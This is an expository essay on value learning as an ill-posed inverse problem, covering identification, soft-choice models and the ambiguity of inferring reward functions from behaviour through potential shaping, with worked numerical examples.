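# Value Learning as an Ill-Posed Inverse Problem: What Behaviour Can and Cannot Reveal About Human Values

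## What makes an inference ill-posed

Value learning is the attempt to work out people's preferences from what they do, say or choose. Artificial intelligence researchers study it because they want to give machines goals that match human wishes, and goals written by hand tend to go wrong in the details. Economists have done something similar for much longer, estimating consumers' preferences from their purchases. Both groups reason backwards from an effect (behaviour) to its cause (preferences). Mathematicians call this kind of problem an inverse problem.

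Inverse problems occur throughout science. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2007) covers two cases, one of which is electrical impedance tomography. An operator fixes electrodes to a person's chest, passes small currents through it, measures the voltages at the skin and tries to reconstruct how well each part of the inside conducts. Physics provides the calculation in the other direction, from the conductivity of the inside to the voltages at the skin. This calculation is the forward map, the rule that gives the data one would see if the unknown quantity had a given value. Solving the inverse problem means working back from the data to the unknown quantity.

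### One equation, two unknowns

Suppose an instrument measures only the sum of two unknown numbers, x and y, so the forward map is F(x, y) = x + y. If x = 3 and y = 7, the reading is 10. But a reading of 10 does not determine x and y, because (3, 7), (6, 4), (−90, 100) and every other point on the line x + y = 10 produce it. A more precise instrument would not help, but a second instrument that measures x − y would. If it reads 2, then x = 6 and y = 4. Assuming that x and y are equal also gives a single answer, (5, 5), which fits the reading of 10 perfectly but is wrong if the true pair is (6, 4).

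The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave the general test for whether a problem is well-posed. *General theory of inverse problems* (Siltanen, 2014) states it as three conditions: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data, so that a small change in the data cannot make the solution jump. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. According to Almasy, Hadamard's 1902 version required only existence and uniqueness, and he emphasised continuity in later work, published in 1923.

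Trying to recover two fixed numbers, x and y, from their sum can illustrate each failure. Existence fails if the instrument reads 10 one minute and 10.1 the next, because no pair of fixed numbers has both sums. Uniqueness fails with the single reading of 10, because many pairs have that sum. Stability fails if a second instrument measures x + 1.01y, which is almost the same as x + y. Readings of 10 and 10.04 give x = 6 and y = 4, but if the second reading changes to 10.05, the answer becomes x = 5 and y = 5. An error of 0.01 in the data changes each unknown by 1.

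That magnification is large but finite, so strictly speaking the answer still varies continuously with the data, though Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems* counts ill-conditioned systems of this kind among its examples. In Hadamard's own example, the magnification has no limit. It concerns Laplace's equation, which can describe the steady temperature in a plate, and the task is to infer the temperature inside from readings along one edge. If the readings form a ripple cos(nx)/n, the solution at a distance y from the edge is cos(nx)cosh(ny)/n. With n = 20, the ripple has a height of 0.05 at the edge and about 12 million one unit into the plate. As n grows, the ripple at the edge shrinks to zero while the solution inside grows without bound.

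Almasy traces the difficulty to a loss of information. Forward maps usually smooth out detail, so a blurred image holds less of it than the object, and the voltages on the skin hold less than the chest. Inverting the map means restoring detail that the data no longer contain. Hadamard believed that physically meaningful problems would always be well-posed, and for many years mathematicians treated ill-posed problems as curiosities. They now treat them as normal and use outside knowledge to choose a stable answer, which is called regularisation. In inferring values, the main difficulty is a lack of uniqueness, which careful measurement cannot fix.

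### Identification and estimation

Econometricians, who fit economic models to data, arrived at the uniqueness condition separately and call it identification. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split statistical inference into two steps. The first, estimation, goes from a finite set of observations to the probability distribution that generated them, and is subject to sampling error. The second, identification, goes from that distribution to the economic behaviour behind it. To study identification on its own, Koopmans assumed that the distribution was fully known, as if from unlimited observations.

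Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave the general formulation a year later, in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. They called two explanations observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed data. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every explanation that the assumptions allow and that is observationally equivalent to the true one, so that unlimited data and the assumptions together determine it uniquely. Otherwise, the values that fit equally well form the identified set, and the quantity is only partially identified. Koopmans and Reiersol credited the idea to earlier economists and to psychologists who had met the problem when they tried to explain test scores by hidden abilities. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, later counted over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone.

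In the two-number example, suppose each reading of x + y has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 readings then has a standard error of 0.1, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.01. The plausible pairs (x, y) fill a band around the line x + y = 10, which gets thinner with every reading but never shorter. More data of the same kind reduce sampling error but do not shrink the identified set, which here is the whole line.

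Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, explicitly connected the two traditions. They point out that identification is only Hadamard's uniqueness condition, and they reserve the word "estimable" for quantities that meet all three of his conditions. A quantity can be identified without being estimable. If the inverse of the forward map is discontinuous, even a tiny error in our knowledge of the distribution may make the answer badly wrong. Identification is therefore necessary but not always sufficient for learning a quantity from data.

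### Supply and demand

The classic case is the market for a single good. A demand curve gives the quantity buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity sellers would offer. The observed price and quantity are those at which the two curves cross, and both curves shift from one period to the next for unrecorded reasons. Even the unlimited record of prices and quantities that Koopmans considered would reveal neither curve.

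Some numbers make this easy to check. Let the true demand curve be q = 10 − p + u and the true supply curve q = 2 + p + v, where q is quantity, p is price, and u and v are unrecorded shifts that average zero. The average price is then 4 and the average quantity 6. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation makes

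q = 7.33 − 0.33p + (2u + v)/3.

This curve slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, and its shift term averages zero. Every price and quantity that the market produces will satisfy it, because they satisfy both of the equations that went into it. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply makes a fake supply curve in the same way, q = 5.2 + 0.2p + (2u + 3v)/5. Without further assumptions about u and v, no statistical test can tell the fake curves from the true ones, however long the record. The difference matters as soon as someone acts on it. If a new tax raises the price that buyers pay by 1, they will buy 1 unit less on the true demand curve but only a third of a unit less on the fake one.

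Now suppose the good is a crop and rainfall r increases the harvest, so that supply becomes q = 2 + p + r + v. Rain doesn't affect what buyers want and isn't affected by the market. We can now rule out the prankster's fake demand curve, because it includes one third of the supply equation and so contains r/3, while true demand doesn't depend on rainfall. We can also find the slope of the true demand curve. Solving the two equations shows that each extra unit of rain lowers the average price by 0.5 and raises the average quantity by 0.5, and dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives a slope of −1. This works because rain shifts the supply curve but, on average, leaves the demand curve where it is, so the points where they cross trace out demand.

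The supply equation remains unidentified, because mixing some of the demand equation into it still breaks none of the model's rules. Identifying it requires a variable that shifts only demand, such as consumers' income in Koopmans's example. A model can also be partly identified. If demand depends on both this year's income and last year's, and supply contains no variable that demand lacks, the data determine the relative importance of the two incomes but not the effect of price on demand.

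All of this depends on assumptions that come from outside the data. If rain had also changed what people wanted to eat, the same division would have produced a wrong slope, and no one could have detected the error from the arithmetic. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against choosing a model because it identifies the quantity one is curious about. They held that the choice should rest on prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps on simplicity. They also explained that data can refute an assumption only if adding it narrows the range of distributions the model could produce, since observations may then fall outside the narrower range.

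### Rewards, policies and planners

Applying any of this to values requires a formal description of behaviour. Economists and computer scientists mostly use the same one, the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026) explain for both audiences in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a commuter driving home, a *state* is everything about the situation that bears on the next choice, such as where the car is and how heavy the traffic is. An *action* is something the driver can do there, such as turning left. The state and the action together determine the chances of each possible next state.

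The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. It formally represents what the driver values, perhaps a quick trip or a pleasant one. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as an 80% chance of turning left at a certain junction when the main road is jammed. Behaviour can reveal at most the policy, so someone who watched the driver forever, in every kind of traffic, would know the policy exactly but would still not have observed the reward function.

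The *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner always picks an action that maximizes expected total discounted reward. A real driver's planner also includes habits, haste and a poor memory for side streets, so two people who want the same things may take different roads home. Most methods assume a particular planner and solve for the reward function. An impossibility result covers the case where both are unknown.

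Instead of inferring a person's values, a machine could copy their policy, which computer scientists call imitation learning. Imitation does not require the person's actions to be sensible, but it reproduces the driver's wrong turns along with the right ones. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a machine that knew what people were trying to achieve could do it better than they can. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) makes a similar point about teaching by demonstration, which relies on a teacher who already knows roughly what to do and so seldom leads to performance far above the human level.

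A reward function should also carry over to conditions that nobody has observed. A policy learned on today's roads may be useless after a bridge closes, but drivers will still want to get home quickly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the machine-learning version of the problem and called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust give an economic example from Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that past behaviour offers almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and calculated how they would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better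 off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Google Maps has also used the method at scale, inferring a reward function for routes from 110 million trips, and the quality of its recommended routes improved by 16–24%.

Whether the reward function carries over depends on having found the right one. Rawat and Rust note that reward functions that explain the same behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, much as the fake demand curve fits every past price but mispredicts the effect of the tax.

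The question has been studied under several names. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory on observed purchases, an approach that became known as revealed preference. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman inverted the usual engineering problem by asking which objectives would make a given rule for steering a system optimal. Russell raised the question for machine learning in 1998, and in 2000 Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect reward, and the inverse version recovers the reward from the behaviour.) Before offering any algorithm, they characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, so it was clear from the start that the answer was not unique. In AI safety, Leike and colleagues, who credit Dewey (2011) with the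 first formal treatment of how to make an artificial agent do what its user intends, proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training the agent to pursue it. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious form of the idea, in which a machine learns a complete account of what people care about from their behaviour and then acts on it. To test whether this could work even in principle, the essay assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the chance to place a person in any simulated situation with false memories of how they got there. That much data eliminates sampling error but leaves the problem of identification.

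## Writing the inference of values as an inverse problem

To ask whether behaviour identifies a person's values, we first have to write down the forward map from values to behaviour. Consider a small example in which someone either sleeps or stays up each evening. Sleeping leaves them rested the next evening and staying up leaves them tired, so there are two states, *rested* and *tired*. Sleeping has a reward of 0. Staying up has a reward of 0.235 when they are rested, since they mildly enjoy it, and −1.151 when they are tired. Their discount factor is 0.5, so tomorrow counts half as much as today. They follow a rule known as soft choice, which means they choose better actions more often than worse ones, so they stay up on 50% of rested evenings and 20% of tired ones. An analyst sees only these two percentages and wants to infer the rewards.

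### Four things to state

The analyst has to state the data, the planner, the person's beliefs about consequences, and the target, which is what the analyst wants to know.

The data in the example are the two percentages, which together make up the policy. Other studies use comparisons or ratings. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats every kind of data as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. If a policy is known to be optimal, the only reward functions left are those under which no other policy earns more. If someone prefers one sequence of events to another, we can drop every reward function that gives the preferred sequence a lower total. When we have several kinds of data, we keep only the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints.

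All of these constraints require an assumed planner, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model. Most algorithms assume either perfect optimisation or one of two versions of soft choice. Skalse and Abate regard all three as simplifications, since a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

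Beliefs matter because people act on the consequences they expect. Someone who thinks they can stay up without being tired the next day has less reason to go to bed. The analyst also has to know which actions were open to the person. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel and daily activities, points out that people who seem to prefer staying at home may do so because they have children to look after or no transport they can use.

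How much we need to infer from the data depends on the goal. Imitating the person requires only their policy, so it doesn't matter whether the inferred rewards are the true ones. Ranking policies also requires comparing their values. Suppose the person is rested tonight. Under one reward function that fits their behaviour, sleeping every night earns 0, while staying up every night earns 0.235 this evening and −1.151 on every later one, for a discounted total of −0.916. Every other reward function that fits equally well also favours sleeping by 0.916, provided that the planner, the beliefs and the discount factor are right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under soft choice, the difference between any two policies is the same across all such reward functions. These comparisons also determine the best policy in the same environment.

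A counterfactual can be more demanding because the environment may change. For instance, the person may start working night shifts, so that sleeping no longer reliably leaves them rested. Skalse and Abate show that, for all three standard planners, the ambiguity is harmless in the old environment but may matter in a new one. The reward function itself is the most demanding target, and an analyst needs it to say how much someone enjoys staying up.

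The reward function therefore often doesn't need to be identified, as long as all the reward functions that fit the behaviour lead to the same answer for the purpose at hand. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods don't check this, but pick one of the fitting reward functions arbitrarily and treat it as the true one.

### Two derivations of soft choice

A perfect optimiser with the rewards in the example would always stay up when rested and always sleep when tired. Real people are rarely that consistent, so any model of their behaviour needs a source of variation. Economists and machine-learning researchers chose different sources but arrived at the same formula.

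The economists' models are called dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust developed them in the 1980s, while studying when a bus company should replace its engines, by extending Daniel McFadden's models of single choices. In these models people always do what they most want, but what they want varies for reasons the analyst can't see. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, including its effect on the future. On any given evening, the person also feels a passing inclination ε(a) towards each action, perhaps because there is a good film on, and chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + ε(a).

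Suppose each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The density of Q(a) + ε(a) at x is then e^(Q(a)−x) · exp(−e^(Q(a)−x)), and the probability that another action b falls below x is exp(−e^(Q(b)−x)). Multiplying the density for a by these probabilities for all the other actions gives

e^(Q(a)) · e^(−x) · exp(−S·e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^(Q(b)) over all actions, including a.

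Adding this up over every x gives the probability of choosing a:

P(a) = e^(Q(a)) / S.

This is soft choice. With the same distribution, if we shift the shocks so that their mean is zero, the expected value of the best action is simply ln S. Economists use the Gumbel distribution largely because it gives such simple formulas. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks, which would be just as natural, do not. They also consider it restrictive to assume, as is usual, that one period's shocks don't carry over into the next. A stressful week that keeps someone up several nights running would break this assumption.

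In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, there are no hidden shocks. The person chooses probabilities instead of actions and receives a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ P(a) ln P(a). For two actions, this is zero if one of them is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when they are equally likely. The person maximises

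Σ P(a)Q(a) − Σ P(a) ln P(a).

Moving a little probability from action b to action a changes the first sum at a rate of Q(a) − Q(b) and the entropy at a rate of ln P(b) − ln P(a). At the best mixture the two changes cancel, so ln P(a) − ln P(b) = Q(a) − Q(b). The probabilities are therefore proportional to e^(Q(a)), as in soft choice. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives ln S, as before.

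Both derivations thus give the same choice probabilities and the same value for arriving in a state, and the equivalence carries over from one evening to a whole life. Writing γ for the discount factor, both models satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(next state)

V(s) = ln of the sum of e^(Q(s, a)) over all actions.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that these equations have exactly one solution, so the same rewards produce the same policy in both models. Kang calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable" based on records of states and actions.

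Both derivations set the strength of the variation to 1. Multiplying both the hidden shocks and the rewards by ten would not change behaviour. The 0.235 for staying up therefore measures the person's enjoyment only relative to the size of their passing inclinations.

### The example computed forwards

For the person deciding whether to sleep, the equations are:

Q(rested, sleep) = 0 + 0.5 V(rested)

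Q(rested, stay up) = 0.235 + 0.5 V(tired)

Q(tired, sleep) = 0 + 0.5 V(rested)

Q(tired, stay up) = −1.151 + 0.5 V(tired)

with V(s) = ln(e^(Q(s, sleep)) + e^(Q(s, stay up))) in each state.

The values appear on both sides, so we solve for them by iteration. We start by setting both V's to zero, as if tomorrow didn't matter. Under soft choice, the person then stays up 56% of the time when rested and 24% when tired. Computing new V's from these Q's gives 49% and 19% in the second round, and repeating the process gives 50% and 20% in the third. Each round at least halves the remaining error in the values because the discount factor is 0.5. The values converge to V(rested) = 1.386 and V(tired) = 0.916.

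| State | Action | Reward | Half of tomorrow's value | Q | e^Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Sleep | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Rested | Stay up | 0.235 | 0.458 | 0.693 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Tired | Sleep | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Tired | Stay up | −1.151 | 0.458 | −0.693 | 0.5 | 20% |

Being tired tomorrow instead of rested is worse for the person by 0.693 − 0.458 = 0.235. When they are rested tonight, this loss equals the pleasure of staying up, so they are equally likely to stay up or go to bed.

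### Taste or noise

The two derivations give the same behaviour but differ on what is good for the person. An app could enforce the routine with the highest total reward, which is to stay up whenever rested and sleep whenever tired. Starting from a rested evening, the total reward is 0.313 under this routine and 0.084 under the person's present behaviour. If the variation in their behaviour is just noise, the app makes them better off.

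If the variation comes from hidden tastes, the app does harm. Without it, the person stays up on the evenings when they most want to, and their true total, which includes this benefit, is V(rested) = 1.386. The app's routine doesn't vary with their mood, so the passing inclinations average out to zero and the total falls to 0.313. The two cases have the same rewards and data but call for opposite advice.

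Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that reinforcement learning first adopted the entropy bonus as a practical way to keep programs exploring. Ziebart and colleagues justified it differently, treating the randomness as the analyst's ignorance. Among all the policies that match certain averages in the data, they chose the most random one to assume nothing further. Their model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data held back for testing. But a model that treats the variation as hidden taste would have made the same predictions, so we can't use this result to decide which interpretation is right.

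Some methods treat the variation explicitly as error. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, applies the soft choice formula to values that assume perfect choices from tomorrow onwards. Skalse and Abate reserve the name "Boltzmann-rational" for this version. With the rewards in the example, it predicts that the person stays up 54% of the time when rested and 23% when tired. An analyst who doesn't know the rewards can't use these predictions to test one planner against the other, because the error model reproduces 50% and 20% exactly if the rewards for staying up are 0 and −1.386.

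Soft choice can also arise when people must spend time or effort to learn what each option is worth, as in Matějka and McKay's model of attention. Their choice probabilities follow the soft choice formula, but an option's apparent value also includes the logarithm of how often they choose it overall. Suppose two options are equally good tonight, but the person picks the first one 80% of the time in general. They will also pick it 80% of the time tonight, and an analyst who assumes ordinary soft choice will infer a difference in value of 1.386 where there is none. The overlap between attention models and hidden-taste models doesn't depend on the Gumbel distribution. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) proved that every model in a very broad class of hidden-taste models has an attention model with the same choice probabilities.

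*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) lists further explanations, including that some people overlook some of the options and that some randomise on purpose. It also mentions that response times, which are evidence beyond the choices themselves, can separate preference from noise under some conditions.

When data from many people are pooled, choices can also look inconsistent because people differ. Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that if A gets 60% of choices over B, everyone may pick A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always pick A and the rest always pick B. In one experiment on snacks, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone shared one scale of value and chose less consistently only when options were close on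 it, the last figure should have been above 84%. KitKats and fruit snacks may be hard to compare, but the figures also fit a population in which everyone is always consistent, about 39% of people like fruit snacks best, and most of the others prefer KitKat to M&M's.

Some patterns of choice can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose 90% of choices favour A over B, 90% favour B over C and only 60% favour A over C. If each person's tastes were fixed, at least 80% of people would prefer A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C, so differences in fixed tastes can't fully explain these choices. In both experiments that Si reanalysed, though, differences between people were enough to explain the data well.

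### Translating between the fields

The two literatures developed separately and have different names for the same objects. The table is based on Rawat's translation and on Rawat and Rust's comparison of the two fields.

| Economics | Machine learning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-period utility, payoff | Reward | 0.235 for staying up when rested |
| Conditional choice probability | Policy | 50% and 20% |
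| Choice-specific value | Q-function | −0.693 for staying up when tired |
| Inclusive value, Emax | Soft value | 1.386 when rested |
| Logit | Softmax, Boltzmann | The rule that turns Q into probabilities |
| Scale of taste shocks | Temperature, weight on entropy | 1 |
| Law of motion | Transition function, dynamics | Staying up leads to tired |
| Reduced-form model | Imitation learning | Recording 50% and 20% without explaining them |

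Words that both fields use cause more trouble. To an economist, a policy is usually something a government sets, such as a tax. A model in economics includes people's preferences and beliefs, whereas in reinforcement learning it means only the environment's transitions and rewards. In economics, the discount factor is a fact about a person, but engineers often adjust it to make an algorithm work better. "Identification" also has a second meaning in engineering, where system identification means learning how an environment behaves well enough to control it.

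### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust show by counting that behaviour can't determine everything in the forward map. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 100%, so a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, or two in the example.

The unknowns include four rewards, one for each action in each state. They also include the person's beliefs about how likely each next state is after each action in each state. With two possible next states, the probability of one determines the other, so these beliefs add four unknowns. The discount factor brings the total to nine. (Rawat and Rust's formula gives 11, mainly because it doesn't use the fact that the probabilities of the next states add up to one.) The gap between the unknowns and what behaviour supplies widens quickly in larger problems. With ten states and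 three actions, there are 301 unknowns and behaviour supplies 20 numbers.

Under soft choice, the two probabilities in the example determine the difference between the Q-values of staying up and sleeping in each state. This difference equals the logarithm of the odds of staying up, which is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 when rested and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 when tired. Each difference combines the reward for staying up tonight with the loss from being tired tomorrow, and how much comes from each can't be determined from behaviour. For the person in the example, the loss of 0.235 reduces a reward of 0.235 to 0 and a reward of −1.151 to −1.386.

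Now consider two other people, whose rewards for staying up are 0 when rested and −1.386 when tired. One cares nothing about tomorrow, so their discount factor is 0. The other has a discount factor of 0.5 but believes that they will be rested tomorrow whatever they do. Both stay up 50% of the time when rested and 20% when tired, exactly like the original person. The three would behave differently only if something changed. Suppose they all take a pill that prevents tiredness, and know that it works. The original person would then stay up on 56% of rested evenings, but the other two would still stay up on 50%, because they never took into account the effect of tiredness on their future rewards.

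Fixing some of the unknowns makes it possible to infer others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could then infer from the direction of each serve how the players thought direction affected their chances of winning.

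Research on values instead has to make assumptions about beliefs to learn rewards. The usual assumption is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from what actually happens. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Most studies also assume a value for the discount factor. In the example, these two assumptions remove five of the nine unknowns and leave four rewards to recover from two numbers, so the analyst is still one number short in each state.

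## Finding every reward that fits when rationality is known

If the analyst knows the person's planner, beliefs and discount factor exactly, only the rewards are unknown. The analyst can then write down the identified set, which contains every reward function that fits the behaviour, and see what those functions have in common. The set's size depends on the planner, and it is largest for the most rational planner.

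### Perfect optimisers

Many different rewards would lead a perfect optimiser to the routine of staying up when rested and sleeping when tired. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and the most extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. The Gradient notes that every policy is optimal under this reward, so watching a perfect optimiser can never rule it out. Watching also can't rule out a reward of 1 for each thing the optimiser does and 0 for everything else.

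Many less silly answers also fit. Suppose the reward for sleeping stays at 0 in both states, and staying up earns u when rested and w when tired. The routine earns u every second evening, so being rested is worth u + u/4 + u/16 + …, or 4u/3. A tired person who goes to bed gets half of that, 2u/3. If they stay up once more and go to bed the next night, they get w + u/3. The routine is therefore optimal whenever u ≥ 0 and w ≤ u/3. The true values, u = 0.235 and w = −1.151, meet these conditions, but so do u = 1 with w = 0.3 and u = 1 with w = −10.

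These rewards can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. For someone who starts rested, staying up every night earns 1.3 more than sleeping every night if the rewards are 1 and 0.3, but 9 less if they are 1 and −10. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour does not determine the ranking of policies in any environment except those with a single state and two actions. It does determine which policies are best, but only if the person sometimes takes each action that is tied for best. Someone who is indifferent between sleeping and staying up but always sleeps behaves exactly like someone who prefers to sleep.

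Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If the rewards for staying up must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives u = 1 and w = −1 for everyone who follows the routine. That avoids the zero reward, but nothing in the behaviour favours this answer over the other rewards that fit.

A soft chooser's behaviour reveals more about its rewards than a perfect optimiser's, because how often it takes each action shows how much worse one action is than another, not only which is best. If all rewards were zero, for example, a soft chooser would stay up on half of all evenings, tired or not, so the observed 20% rules out all-zero rewards.

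### Potential shaping

Even so, infinitely many reward functions fit a soft chooser's behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the states that might come next. This change is called potential shaping. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, to give learning programs extra rewards as hints without changing which policy is best.

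The person loses γΦ(s′) in reward for moving to s′ and gains Φ(s′) at the next step. Discounting makes that later gain worth γΦ(s′) now, so the two cancel exactly.

In the example, let Φ be 0 for rested and 2 for tired. Staying up when rested leads to being tired, so we subtract 0.5 × 2 = 1 from its reward, which falls from 0.235 to −0.765. Sleeping when tired gains 2, so its reward rises from 0 to 2. Staying up when tired gains 2 and loses 1, so its reward rises from −1.151 to −0.151. Sleeping when rested still has a reward of 0. The new rewards seem to describe a different person, who dislikes late nights when rested and loves going to bed when tired, but this person still stays up on exactly 50% of rested evenings and 20% of tired ones.

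The proof takes only a few lines, and Kang gives it in this notation. Suppose that shaping raises the value of each state by Φ(s), so that V′(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Then

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] + γ E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)]

= r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + Φ(s)

= Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

The Q-value of every action in state s changes by the same amount, Φ(s). This adds Φ(s) to the logarithm of the sum of e^Q, so V′(s) = V(s) + Φ(s), as we supposed. The equations have only one solution, so these are the correct values. The new probability of choosing an action is e^(Q(s,a)+Φ(s)) divided by the sum of such terms over all actions. The factor e^(Φ(s)) cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the choice probabilities don't change.

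A special case is adding the same amount to every reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, setting Φ to 2 in both states adds 2 − 1 = 1 to all four rewards. Behaviour can therefore show how the options compare, but not whether someone's evenings are mostly pleasant or mostly miserable.

### Why nothing else fits

For a soft chooser whose rewards depend only on the state and the action, potential shaping produces the entire identified set. To see why, note that soft choice implies ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

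r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

If two reward functions produce the same policy, the term ln π(a|s) is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. This leaves the difference between their value functions in the current state, minus γ times the average of that difference in the next state. The two reward functions therefore differ by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between the value functions.

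Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a slightly stronger result. Whatever value we choose for each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The identified set therefore has one free number per state, which is the shortfall we found by counting.

The table shows three of the reward functions that fit the example. The last one comes from setting the value of both states to zero, which makes each reward the logarithm of the action's probability.

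| | Original | Shaped with Φ(tired) = 2 | Both states worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for sleeping when rested | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Reward for staying up when rested | 0.235 | −0.765 | −0.693 |
| Reward for sleeping when tired | 0 | 2 | −0.223 |
| Reward for staying up when tired | −1.151 | −0.151 | −1.609 |
| Value of being rested | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Value of being tired | 0.916 | 2.916 | 0 |
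| Evenings up when rested | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Evenings up when tired | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With the original rewards, being tired is worse than being rested. With the shaped rewards, being tired is better, and staying up is a small sacrifice for an enjoyable early night tomorrow. With the rewards in the last column, the person doesn't care which state they are in. Even an analyst who knew the planner, the beliefs and the discount factor, and who watched forever, could not tell whether this person minds being tired.

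John Rust had shown that dynamic discrete choice models are generally not identified, meaning that different payoffs can explain the same choices. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much the analyst must assume to recover the payoffs. They proved that in a two-period model, once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action, the choices determine all the other payoffs. If the analyst fixes these differently, other payoffs fit the choices just as well.

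They also found a quantity that requires no assumption about the reference action's future payoffs. It compares two plans: taking some action now and the reference action at the next step, or taking the reference action both times. In each case the person then chooses freely. Suppose sleeping is the reference action and the person is rested. With the original rewards, staying up tonight and sleeping tomorrow beats sleeping on both nights by 0.235. With the shaped rewards, the advantage is −0.765 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.235, and the last column gives the same figure. Both plans start and end with the person rested, so shaping adds the same total to each. Behaviour reveals the total advantage of staying up and then sleeping, but not how much of it comes from the late night and how much from the early night after it.

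### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far each reward has depended on the current state and the action, but it may also depend on the state that follows. Someone might enjoy a late night more if they wake up fresh afterwards. Skalse and Abate find that this adds another source of ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. A person choosing an action doesn't yet know which state will follow, so only the average reward over the possible next states affects the choice. We can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. We can also give any reward to an outcome that never occurs.

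They illustrate this with a grid on which someone can step up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to end directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 for ending up in any of these squares. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the diagonal ones, so a step to the right still averages 1. With mirror-image rewards for steps to the left, the two reward functions produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. If the floor dries and every step lands where the person intends, the first gives 1 for a step to the right and the second gives −1.

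Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and redistribution together account for all the ambiguity under both soft choice and their Boltzmann-rational planner, which treats the variation as error. The two planners' identified sets therefore have the same form, but the sets are different. No shaping turns the soft-choice rewards for staying up, 0.235 and −1.151, into the error model's 0 and −1.386, because any shaping that leaves both rewards for sleeping at 0 also leaves the rewards for staying up unchanged.

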